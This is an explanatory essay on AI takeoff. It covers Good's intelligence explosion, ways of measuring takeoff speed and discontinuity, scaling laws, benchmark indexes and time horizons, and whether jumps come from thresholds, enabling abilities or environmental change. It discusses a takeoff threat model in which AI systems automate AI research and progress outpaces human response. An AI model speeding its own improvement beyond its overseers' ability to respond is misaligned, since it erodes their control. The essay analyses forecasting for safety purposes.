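# What drives AI takeoff: thresholds, enabling abilities or a changing environment

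## Takeoff and how jumps in AI progress are measured

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People have long argued about how quickly this would happen, how much warning they would get, and what would set it off. Writers have proposed that it would start when steady improvement passes a level where its effects multiply, when AI gains one missing ability that makes many others possible, or when the computing power, data and training tasks available to the AI start growing faster. Choosing between these explanations takes evidence about sudden progress, and whether progress looks sudden depends on what researchers measure and what they plot it against.

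The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. At the end of a paper on artificial neural circuits, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would then follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Good thought a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it came near a "critical size". Once designers reached that size, excellent machines would go from nonexistent to common within "a very short transition period". Good therefore thought it important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers first, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

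The better-known statement came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also guessed that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

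Most later writers took from Good the idea of a feedback loop in which machines improve machines. The critical size is a separate idea. A machine that improves at a steady pace may be of little use for a long time and then suddenly become very useful.

### The speed of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also modeled the pace as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, gives as follows:

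rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Progress can therefore speed up because effort increases or because the same effort produces more improvement.

It is hard to measure takeoff by its duration without an agreed start and finish. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world economic output instead. Under this test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades.

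The research group AI Impacts looked for times in history when output doubled in *n* years without having doubled before in 4*n* years, which would fail the general form of this test. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports two cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. The other case falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and is less certain because the records are sparse.

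*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the test can also go wrong in the other direction, because AI may have little effect on total output until it is already large. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 units while the AI-driven part quadruples every year. When the AI part reaches 50, total output is 150, up from 100.2 four years earlier. A year later the AI part is 200 and the total is 300. The test counts this takeoff as fast because output doubled in one year with no four-year doubling before it, even though AI grew at the same rate all along.

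Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, avoids the problem by counting tasks. It defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's median estimate was three years.

### Discontinuity and approximate continuity

People who call a takeoff "fast" may mean that progress breaks with its past trend, that it is rapid, or that it reaches some point soon. Each can be true without the others. A quantity that has doubled every month for ten years is growing rapidly without breaking its trend. If a quantity's growth rises from 1 percent a year to 5 percent, its trend has broken but it is still growing slowly. A developer one small step from human-level AI may get there within months even at a modest pace, because arrival time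 also depends on the distance left. Forecasts that extend the past trend fail when it breaks, and a short time to arrival leaves little room to respond even if every forecaster saw it coming.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, provides the usual measure of breaks in trend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a person can.) A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure substantially above the level extrapolated from past progress. Its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a measure had been rising by *g* units a year and one advance adds *d* units, the discontinuity is *d*/*g* years. In 2007, the ratings of the best computer chess programs jumped by just over five years of progress at previous rates.

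AI Impacts acknowledges that extending a trend requires judgment. It also excludes measures that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter ever produced would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters. Good's feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity under this definition, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. But if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it might not notice the difference between the loop and a discontinuity.

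These definitions all measure AI progress against calendar time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead measure it against inputs. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to these inputs. They don't assume the same about calendar time, because they think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so speed up the growth of the inputs themselves.

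Whether AI progress looks like a jump can depend on what it is plotted against. Suppose ability rises by one point for every tenfold increase in inputs. If inputs grow fourfold a year, about the rate Shah and colleagues report for computation in the largest training runs, ability rises by 0.6 points a year. If automated researchers then raise inputs a hundredfold in one year, ability rises by 2 points that year. The curve bends sharply upward when ability is plotted against time, but remains a straight line when it is plotted against inputs on a logarithmic scale.

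The assumption allows surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model should not go in one step from always failing at a task to reliably succeeding, and a sudden gain should be limited to a narrow skill. The supporting evidence is also imprecise. In work that Shah and colleagues cite, Owen (2024) extrapolated broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) were much more accurate, predicting average error on 17 tasks to within 1 point from models that used a twentieth of the computation.

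This appeals to developers because they can test safety measures one scale-up at a time. The main weakness is probably that research effort is much harder to measure than the number of chips. Once AI systems do most of the research, almost any jump in ability could be attributed afterward to a jump in research effort, unless someone had been measuring that effort independently.

### Training, scaling laws and effective compute

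A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions.

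After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. This stage therefore requires a supply of tasks whose results a person or program can check, in addition to the text needed for pretraining.

Pretraining improves with striking regularity. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computation (usually shortened to "compute"), data and model size increase, with trends spanning six orders of magnitude. Researchers call such fitted curves scaling laws. In the simplest form, where *L* is the error, *C* the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data, the law reads

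*L* = *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by about 11 percent. Equal percentage cuts in error therefore need equal multiples of compute, which is why charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic axis.

Better algorithms shift the curve, because they let a developer reach the same error with less compute. Effective compute combines actual compute with algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means efficiency grew roughly 2.8-fold a year. With actual compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. Davidson's three-year takeoff corresponds to a ten-thousandfold increase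 in effective compute.

### Pretraining loss, the capabilities index and time horizon

Pretraining loss is the error that scaling laws predict, and a lower loss is better. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. Researchers average this over a large body of text, and some call the average log-perplexity.

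Bits are a good unit for measuring prediction, but nobody knows how to convert them into a measure of ability. An early drop in loss of a whole bit may reflect little more than learning spelling and common phrases, while a much smaller drop later could come from learning to follow an argument. Loss also depends on the text chosen for the test. And because it describes the base model, it doesn't include gains from reinforcement learning.

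The research group Epoch AI works from test results instead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number per model. The index rests on a statistical model borrowed from human testing:

score = σ(*s* · (*C* − *D*))

In this formula, *C* is the model's capability (not compute, which it stood for above), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With *s* set to 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. Epoch AI estimates *C*, *D* and *s* for all the models and benchmarks together from the table of known scores, which lets it compare models that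 were never tested on the same benchmarks.

The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. Epoch AI first put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and, after changing the scale, at 150, which is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The spacing between models is a bigger concern because it depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumed, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. The choice of curve seems to make little difference to the broad picture, but the choice of benchmarks could matter more. Test designers target whatever is hard for current models, and if newer tests distinguish between models more finely than older ones did, steady improvement can look like acceleration.

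METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the fitted success rate is 50 percent. Working time is an easy measure to understand, but it depends on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers at maintenance tasks from METR's code.

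Hours are not obviously a unit of ability either. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, that increase is larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to only about 1.3 doublings. All three measures rank models reasonably well, but the size of the gaps between models and any change in the rate of progress depend on the scale used.

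The size of a discontinuity also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Suppose a time horizon has doubled every year and now stands at one hour, and the next model raises it to four hours. That jump equals two years of earlier progress when measured in doublings, but six years when measured in minutes, because it adds 180 minutes and the past year added 30.

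## Three explanations of rapid progress and how to tell them apart

The driver of a speed-up in AI is the change that explains why progress sped up when it did. Electricity and neural networks were necessary for every recent advance, but they existed long before, so they can't explain the timing. Similarly, when someone turns on a lamp, the light depends on the switch, the bulb, the wiring and the power supply, but people usually name the switch as the cause because it changed last. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) use this example to warn against treating the switch as the only cause. The switch does, however, explain why the light came on at that moment.

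The three candidate drivers are a threshold, an enabling ability and a change in the environment. Simple models show how they differ. In each model, *x* is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so adding 1 to *x* means ten times as much effective compute. At first *x* rises by 0.5 a year, so effective compute roughly triples each year. The real rate has been faster, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic easy.

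### Thresholds

A threshold is a level at which a small further gain in a smoothly rising quantity has a large effect. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which can improve gradually for a long time until one of them can reach the next island. A simple model is

performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−6(*x* − *x*₀)))

where *x*₀ is the threshold and performance is the fraction of some set of tasks that an AI system completes. Two years before the threshold, the system completes about 0.25 percent of the tasks. A year later it completes 5 percent, at the threshold 50 percent, and a year after that 95 percent. Yet *x* rose by the same 0.5 every year, and nobody invented anything new or bought chips any faster than before.

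The number 6 sets how steep the curve is. If it were 1, the climb from 5 to 95 percent would take about twelve years, and few people would call it a jump. Chess ratings follow a fairly gentle curve like this. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* reports that chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year for 40 years. At that pace, the standard rating formula implies that a grandmaster's expected score against the programs falls from 81 to 19 percent over the ten years centered on the point where the two are equally strong.

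Other thresholds separate a process that dies out from one that keeps growing. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At a *k* of 0.9994, the reaction levels off. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold. Unlike the S-shaped curve, which flattens out at 100 percent, growth above *k* = 1 continues until something stops it.

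### Enabling abilities

An enabling ability is one whose absence holds back many others, so gaining it releases them. In the simplest model, overall performance equals the score of the weakest skill. An AI research assistant that scores 0.9 at writing code, 0.9 at reading papers and 0.2 at remembering what it did the day before would have an overall performance of 0.2. Perfecting its coding and reading would not change that, but raising its memory to 0.9 would raise its overall performance to 0.9.

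Taking the minimum of the three scores is an extreme assumption, but multiplying them also produces a large rise, from 0.16 to 0.73. Averaging them produces a smaller one, from 0.67 to 0.9. The explanation therefore requires skills that can't easily substitute for one another.

It also requires the other skills to be strong already. If the scores were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, fixing the weakest would raise performance only to 0.3, because the next-weakest skill would then be the limit. The missing ability also has to arrive quickly. If memory improved by 0.1 a year, overall performance would take seven years to climb from 0.2 to 0.9. In practice, an ability that arrives suddenly probably comes from a new technique.

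### Environmental change

An environmental change is a change in the learner's surroundings, such as compute, data, training tasks or accumulated knowledge, rather than in its design. The model is the same straight line as in the earlier example of automated researchers, where each unit of *x* adds 10 points. If the growth of *x* rises from 0.5 to 2 units a year, the yearly gain rises from 5 points to 20.

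A faster rise in *x* counts as environmental only if it comes from something outside the learner, such as more chips, and not from better algorithms. Training tasks are harder to measure on a scale. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo, 2020) contrasts an "easy paths hypothesis", under which many training environments would lead to general intelligence, with a "hard paths hypothesis", under which few would. If the hard-paths view is right, a developer might gain little from doubling its number of tasks, then gain a lot from adding a few of the right kind. Which view is right also depends on the type of model and how training adjusts it, so the learner and the environment can't be completely separated.

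### Missing gears, secret sauce and other names

Writers on takeoff rarely distinguish these three drivers. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a threshold effect with the same reactor example. It then applies the idea to human brains growing three or four times larger than those of chimpanzees, to a last "missing piece" such as long-term memory, and to AI systems that build smarter AI systems. In the terms used above, the larger brain is a possible threshold and the missing piece is an enabling ability. AI systems building smarter AI systems is a feedback loop with its own threshold, reached when each round of improvement begins to produce more than one further round, but any of the three drivers could push AI over it.

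The looseness does little harm to the book's main argument, which requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people. It matters more for forecasting, because a developer can reach a threshold in scale by continuing to scale up but might never get a missing piece that way.

Two other common names are "missing gear" and "secret sauce". *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, describes a small last piece before a jump. A companion page, *Secret sauce for intelligence*, describes a last piece that is a big breakthrough. Both are enabling abilities, because the size of an idea doesn't determine the size of its effect. The wiki also calls the missing gear "payoff thresholds", but then expresses doubt that they are the same. Its example is an AI that is useless for AI research at an IQ of 30 and helpful at 35. This is a threshold because the AI needs no new part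 to become helpful.

Writers use the same evidence to support different mechanisms. The wiki lists the gap between chimpanzees and humans as support for both the missing gear and the secret sauce. Paul Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, attributes the same gap to changes in what evolution selected for, which is an environmental explanation.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, considers whether hardware or software will be the last thing to fall into place before AI reaches roughly human level. If it is hardware, a jump requires a threshold, meaning that ability departs from its earlier relationship with compute just short of the amount needed. If it is software, a jump requires either that few breakthroughs remain, so that the last one covers much of the distance, or that the last step is a "missing gear". The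 example given is simulating a human brain on a computer, where getting 99 percent of the way would presumably give far less than 99 percent of the ability.

The project puts the feedback loop in a separate module, which seems right because a loop can start gradually and a jump can happen without one. Environmental change fits the scheme less well. The project allows a hardware overhang, a large stock of computing power ready for the first human-level systems, to cause a jump after AI reaches human level. It treats difficulty in finding good training environments as a reason to expect that more breakthroughs remain. But it doesn't seem to include a separate way for a sudden increase in chips or training tasks to cause a jump before human-level AI.

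### What each explanation predicts

One laboratory's results over time can look the same under all three explanations, so it helps to compare two laboratories. In the table, the leading laboratory reaches *x* = 26 in 2026, when the follower is at 25. Both normally move at 0.5 a year, so the follower is two years behind.

| Explanation | Leader | Follower | Plotted against *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at *x* = 26 | Jumps around 2026 | Jumps around 2028 | Both jump at 26 |
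| Enabling technique that both adopt in 2026 | Jumps in 2026 | Jumps in 2026 | Leader jumps at 26, follower at 25 |
| Leader's inputs grow faster from 2026 | Speeds up in 2026 | Keeps its old pace | Both stay on the same straight line |

Real cases are messier, because laboratories copy each other and buy from the same suppliers. If a new generation of chips reaches everyone in the same year, all the laboratories speed up together, just as they would after adopting a published technique. Only the plot against inputs would then tell the two explanations apart. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related distinction in *Debating Yudkowsky*, where he doesn't count the general advantages of computer hardware over brains as special insights, since all competing AI teams have them. Such an advantage might explain why the whole field sped up, but not why one team pulled ahead.

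The test also requires inputs that can be counted without looking at the results, such as chips, training tokens or tasks. Effective compute is unsuitable because it counts the performance gain from a new technique as extra compute. When performance is plotted against effective compute, the jump disappears, and an enabling technique looks exactly like an environmental change.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, keep compute and technique apart with the formula

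capability = *k* · log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute (unrelated to the reactor's *k*), and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. If compute starts growing faster, the change is environmental. If *b* jumps, the cause is a new recipe. But a recipe includes data as well as algorithms, so a jump in *b* alone doesn't show that anyone found an enabling ability. If capability stays on its old trend while some practical result rises sharply, the likely explanation is a threshold.

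*k* is hard to estimate because laboratories tend to increase compute and improve their recipes at the same time. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with small and large versions built to the same recipe. Their average *k* implies that better recipes added about 0.30 units of capability a year, out of a total of 0.55 for the best models. Fourfold yearly growth in compute would add another 0.23, nearly all of the rest. But *k* varied a lot between the families, and estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed for a given capability range from none to fiftyfold.

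There may also have been no acceleration to explain. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data without any, and it gave a false positive 38 percent of the time on average.

### The counterfactual test

The most direct way to identify what drove a speed-up is to ask which single change, if removed, would have prevented it. We can imagine progress without the new technique but with inputs growing as they did, and then with the technique but with inputs growing at their old rate. If the speed-up would still have happened when it did in both cases, a threshold is the best remaining explanation, because the old trend would have crossed it anyway.

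Rothman and Greenland define the cause of an event as something without which the event would not have happened, or would not have happened until later. By this definition, a technique can cause a speed-up in AI progress even if its absence would only have delayed the speed-up. Delay is the more realistic outcome, since a rival laboratory would probably have found the same technique eventually. A good answer therefore includes an estimate of the delay.

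Researchers can run a version of this test, called an ablation, by removing one component of a model and training it again. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports ablations of several improvements to language models. Multiplying the individual gains suggested that a modern model should need 21.7 times less compute than an older design. The measured reduction was 7.9 times, apparently because the effects of the improvements partly overlapped.

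This kind of overlap can make the test fail. If a laboratory uses two memory techniques and either one would raise the research assistant's memory from 0.2 to 0.9, removing only one changes nothing. The test would then wrongly rule out both, unless the laboratory also removed them together.

It can also help to imagine adding resources instead of removing them. In the discussion under the 2020 post, Ngo asks whether people with 10,000 times today's compute and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI. If not, the training environment is a bottleneck, even if more chips would help now.

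### When causes work together

Sometimes an enabling ability appears only above a certain scale. In the research assistant, memory might follow the steep threshold curve while the other skills stay at 0.9. Both laboratories would then see a jump at the same *x*, and many tasks would improve together because they all needed memory. The driver is a threshold, since only scale changed, and the ability explains why so many tasks improved. One check is to give a smaller model the missing ability another way, such as with an external notebook. If its performance also jumps, the ability matters apart from scale.

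A technique may also make additional compute more useful. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, replaced them. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, they got a factor of 352 for an early Transformer recipe. That figure is quite uncertain because all the models they trained had fewer than 30 million parameters.

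The scaling laws from the previous section show why the advantage grows. If error falls as *C*^(−*b*) and the new design has a larger *b*, the amount of compute it saves grows in proportion to

*C*^(1 − *b*(old)/*b*(new))

If the old exponent is three quarters of the new one, each ten-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by ten. A laboratory that tried the new design at a small scale might see little reason to switch.

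This means the measured rate of "algorithmic progress" depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that share one modern design and differ only in compute budget, which grows over time. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout. Because the algorithm never changes, the yearly gains come from using more compute with an old invention, though without that invention the added compute would have been much less effective.

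People then ask how much of the progress each cause produced. For example, more compute alone might raise a system's score from 20 to 30, a new technique alone might raise it from 20 to 25, and the two together might raise it to 80. Of that 60-point gain, 10 points come from compute alone, 5 come from the technique alone, and the other 45 appear only when both are present. Weitze (2025) shows that a causal decomposition gives each cause its individual effect plus some share of the joint effect, and that there is no single correct share. Compute could therefore get credit for anything from 10 to 55 points, or 17 to 92 percent of the gain.

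The counterfactual test doesn't settle the matter either. Without the compute, the system loses 55 points, and without the technique it loses 50, which adds up to more than the whole gain. The same problem arises in epidemiology. In a hypothetical example from Rothman and Greenland, people who smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 cases per 100,000 a year. The rate would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink, so smoking is responsible for 75 percent of the cases and drinking for 67 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many cases need both. *The causal pie model* applies the same reasoning to a lamp that can't work without five things, and gets a total of "500% causality".

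The cause people notice depends on what varies around them. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which chickens get only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one breed and thinks it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and varies the feed, blames the diet. Two laboratories can likewise be right about what changed in their own case and still name different causes of progress. One with idle chips will credit the technique that put them to use, and one that has had the technique for years will credit its new chips.

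Shares do make sense when causes add up. Sober (2010) points out in *Apportioning causal responsibility* that in classical physics we can work out whether a particle's acceleration owes more to gravity or to electricity, because each produces its own force. The formula from Ho and colleagues is additive in the same way, so 0.30 units for recipes and 0.23 for compute are meaningful shares as long as every recipe has the same *k*. The Transformer results suggest that a new recipe can change *k*. When that happens, it is more useful to estimate how long the speed-up would have been delayed without the extra compute and, separately, without the technique.

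## Thresholds: smooth improvement with a sudden effect

### The chain reaction analogy

To explain a speed-up by a threshold, someone has to say which quantity was rising smoothly and why a small further rise had such a large effect. Physicists can do both for a nuclear reactor. The quantity is *k*, and small changes in it matter because they compound. Each fission causes *k* more on average, which cause *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total number of fissions that follow from a single one, counting the first, is

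1 / (1 − *k*)

This comes to 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit.

The boundary looks sharp only after many rounds. After 100 rounds, a reaction with a *k* of 0.99 has shrunk to 37 percent of its starting strength, and one with a *k* of 1.01 has grown 2.7-fold. After 1,000 rounds, the weaker reaction has practically died out, while the stronger one has grown about 21,000-fold.

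The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that the neutrons don't behave any differently at this point. There is just slightly more uranium, and the same process has a very different result. The supplement seems right, at least, to conclude from this that steady progress in AI, such as the roughly exponential rise in METR's time horizon, doesn't guarantee gradual consequences.

But the analogy doesn't show that minds have anything like *k*. In a chain reaction, a process produces more of the same process. AI systems that do AI research might work this way. But when a chatbot answers a question well, that doesn't cause more good answers, so any sudden rise in its usefulness must have another cause.

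Physicists could also predict when they would reach their threshold. As Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium, they measured the neutron intensity. The reciprocal of the intensity shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − *k*, so by plotting it they could predict roughly which layer would start the reaction. AI researchers have no such plot for general intelligence. According to the supplement, a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross a critical threshold, or crossing it might take a new design and a decade of research.

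### Thresholds in the model, the test and the use

A sudden gain can come from a change inside the network, from how testers score it, or from what people can do with the results.

A well-studied change inside the network occurs early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Anthropic, 2022) tracked Transformers of various sizes during training. Within a narrow window, the networks formed components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. In the same window, the networks became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the otherwise smooth loss curve showed a visible bump. Networks with a single layer, which can't form these components, had no such bump. The change in the larger networks was a new mechanism, so it didn't depend on how they were scored.

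Tests can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. The supplement gives the example of a bacterial colony that doubles every hour. It takes a day or two to become visible to the naked eye, then only hours more to cover the dish. The growth rate is constant, but the eye can't detect small colonies. A test that scores everything below a certain level as zero misses early progress in the same way.

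The threshold for being useful may differ from the threshold for passing a test. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. An agent can therefore pass the tests well before anyone wants to use its code. Conversely, a model that is usually wrong may still be very useful to someone who can easily recognize a good answer.

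### Reliability over long tasks

Smooth improvement can produce a sudden effect without any new mechanism. Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
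| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent can take it from usually failing a 100-step task to usually succeeding, even though the improvement looks tiny when measured on single steps.

The last column shows why time horizon can grow so fast. When errors are rare, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. By this formula, the rise in time horizon from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 implies that the chance of a fatal mistake per minute of work fell from about 0.24 to 0.10 percent.

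The arithmetic also limits how sudden the effect can be. To go from 5 to 95 percent success on a task of any fixed length, an agent has to cut its error rate about 58-fold, or almost six halvings. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German article on AI progress, cites a METR estimate that time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the transition takes about 21 months. This is faster than most technologies improve, but compounding errors alone wouldn't produce a noticeable change within a few weeks.

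Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. Some steps are much harder than others, so an agent may fail mostly at the same step. Agents can also fix their own mistakes. One that gets 99 percent of steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its errors has an effective success rate of 99.9 percent per step. Its success on the 100-step task rises from 37 to 90 percent, even though it makes as many mistakes as before.

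### Coding agents in November 2025

Many programmers reported a change of this kind in late 2025, when coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, became much more useful to them. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who has collected their accounts, attributed the change to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which he said had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which they could solve much harder coding problems. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul Ford, a writer and former software executive, used one to clean up a large data set, a job for which Ford's old firm would have charged $350,000.

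Benchmark scores changed much less. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its new coding model solved 77.9 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in September, solved 77.2 percent.

A simple calculation shows how steady improvement could have had this effect. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer does the job by hand after all. If the agent succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time in minutes is

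20 + 60 · (1 − *q*)

At a success rate of 30 percent, using the agent takes 62 minutes on average, slightly longer than doing the task without it. At 50 percent it takes 50 minutes, and at 90 percent 26 minutes. The time saved grows linearly with the success rate, but the programmer's decision switches from no to yes once the rate passes one third. Someone who last tried agents just below that point and returned a few months later would think they had suddenly started working.

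This makes a threshold in usefulness plausible, but the evidence is mostly testimony from enthusiasts, and there are other possible explanations. One is an enabling ability. OpenAI had just trained its coding model to summarize its own work as its memory filled up, so that it could continue for millions of tokens. OpenAI said this let the model complete tasks that would previously have failed. But Willison noted that Anthropic's agent already did something similar, so this ability probably can't explain the whole change.

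### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued for several years over whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected published results for several model families and plotted scores against training compute. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and about 2 × 10²² training operations, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did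 far better.

These results worried people who wanted to forecast dangerous abilities, because the flat part of each curve gave no hint of what came next.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how answers were scored. If an answer has five tokens and the grader accepts only a perfect match, the score is roughly the accuracy per token raised to the fifth power, the same calculation as for reliability over five steps. As accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent.

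Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in several ways. When they graded GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement became smooth. With enough test questions, they found that even the smaller models scored slightly above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

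"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" showed convincingly that a jump in a score needn't reflect a jump in the network. The jump can still matter, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a proof with one false step. For tasks like these, an all-or-nothing score matches what people need. A score that gives partial credit is useful for forecasting, since it can reveal progress before the all-or-nothing score moves, much as Fermi's neutron counts revealed progress before the chain reaction became self-sustaining.

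*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) revived part of the original claim. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them at many points during training. On MMLU and a set of school maths problems, all three did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. A small model trained for longer and a large one trained for less time had about the same abilities at the same loss. This may explain why GPT-3 and LaMDA improved suddenly at different amounts of compute, since different training recipes need different amounts of compute to reach the same loss. The bend in the curve also remained with finer scores.

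Finer scores don't remove every bend in the performance curve, partly because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probability the model gives the wrong options. A model may steadily improve at predicting text while raising the probability of the correct option and a tempting wrong one equally. Its score then stays flat until it begins to distinguish them.

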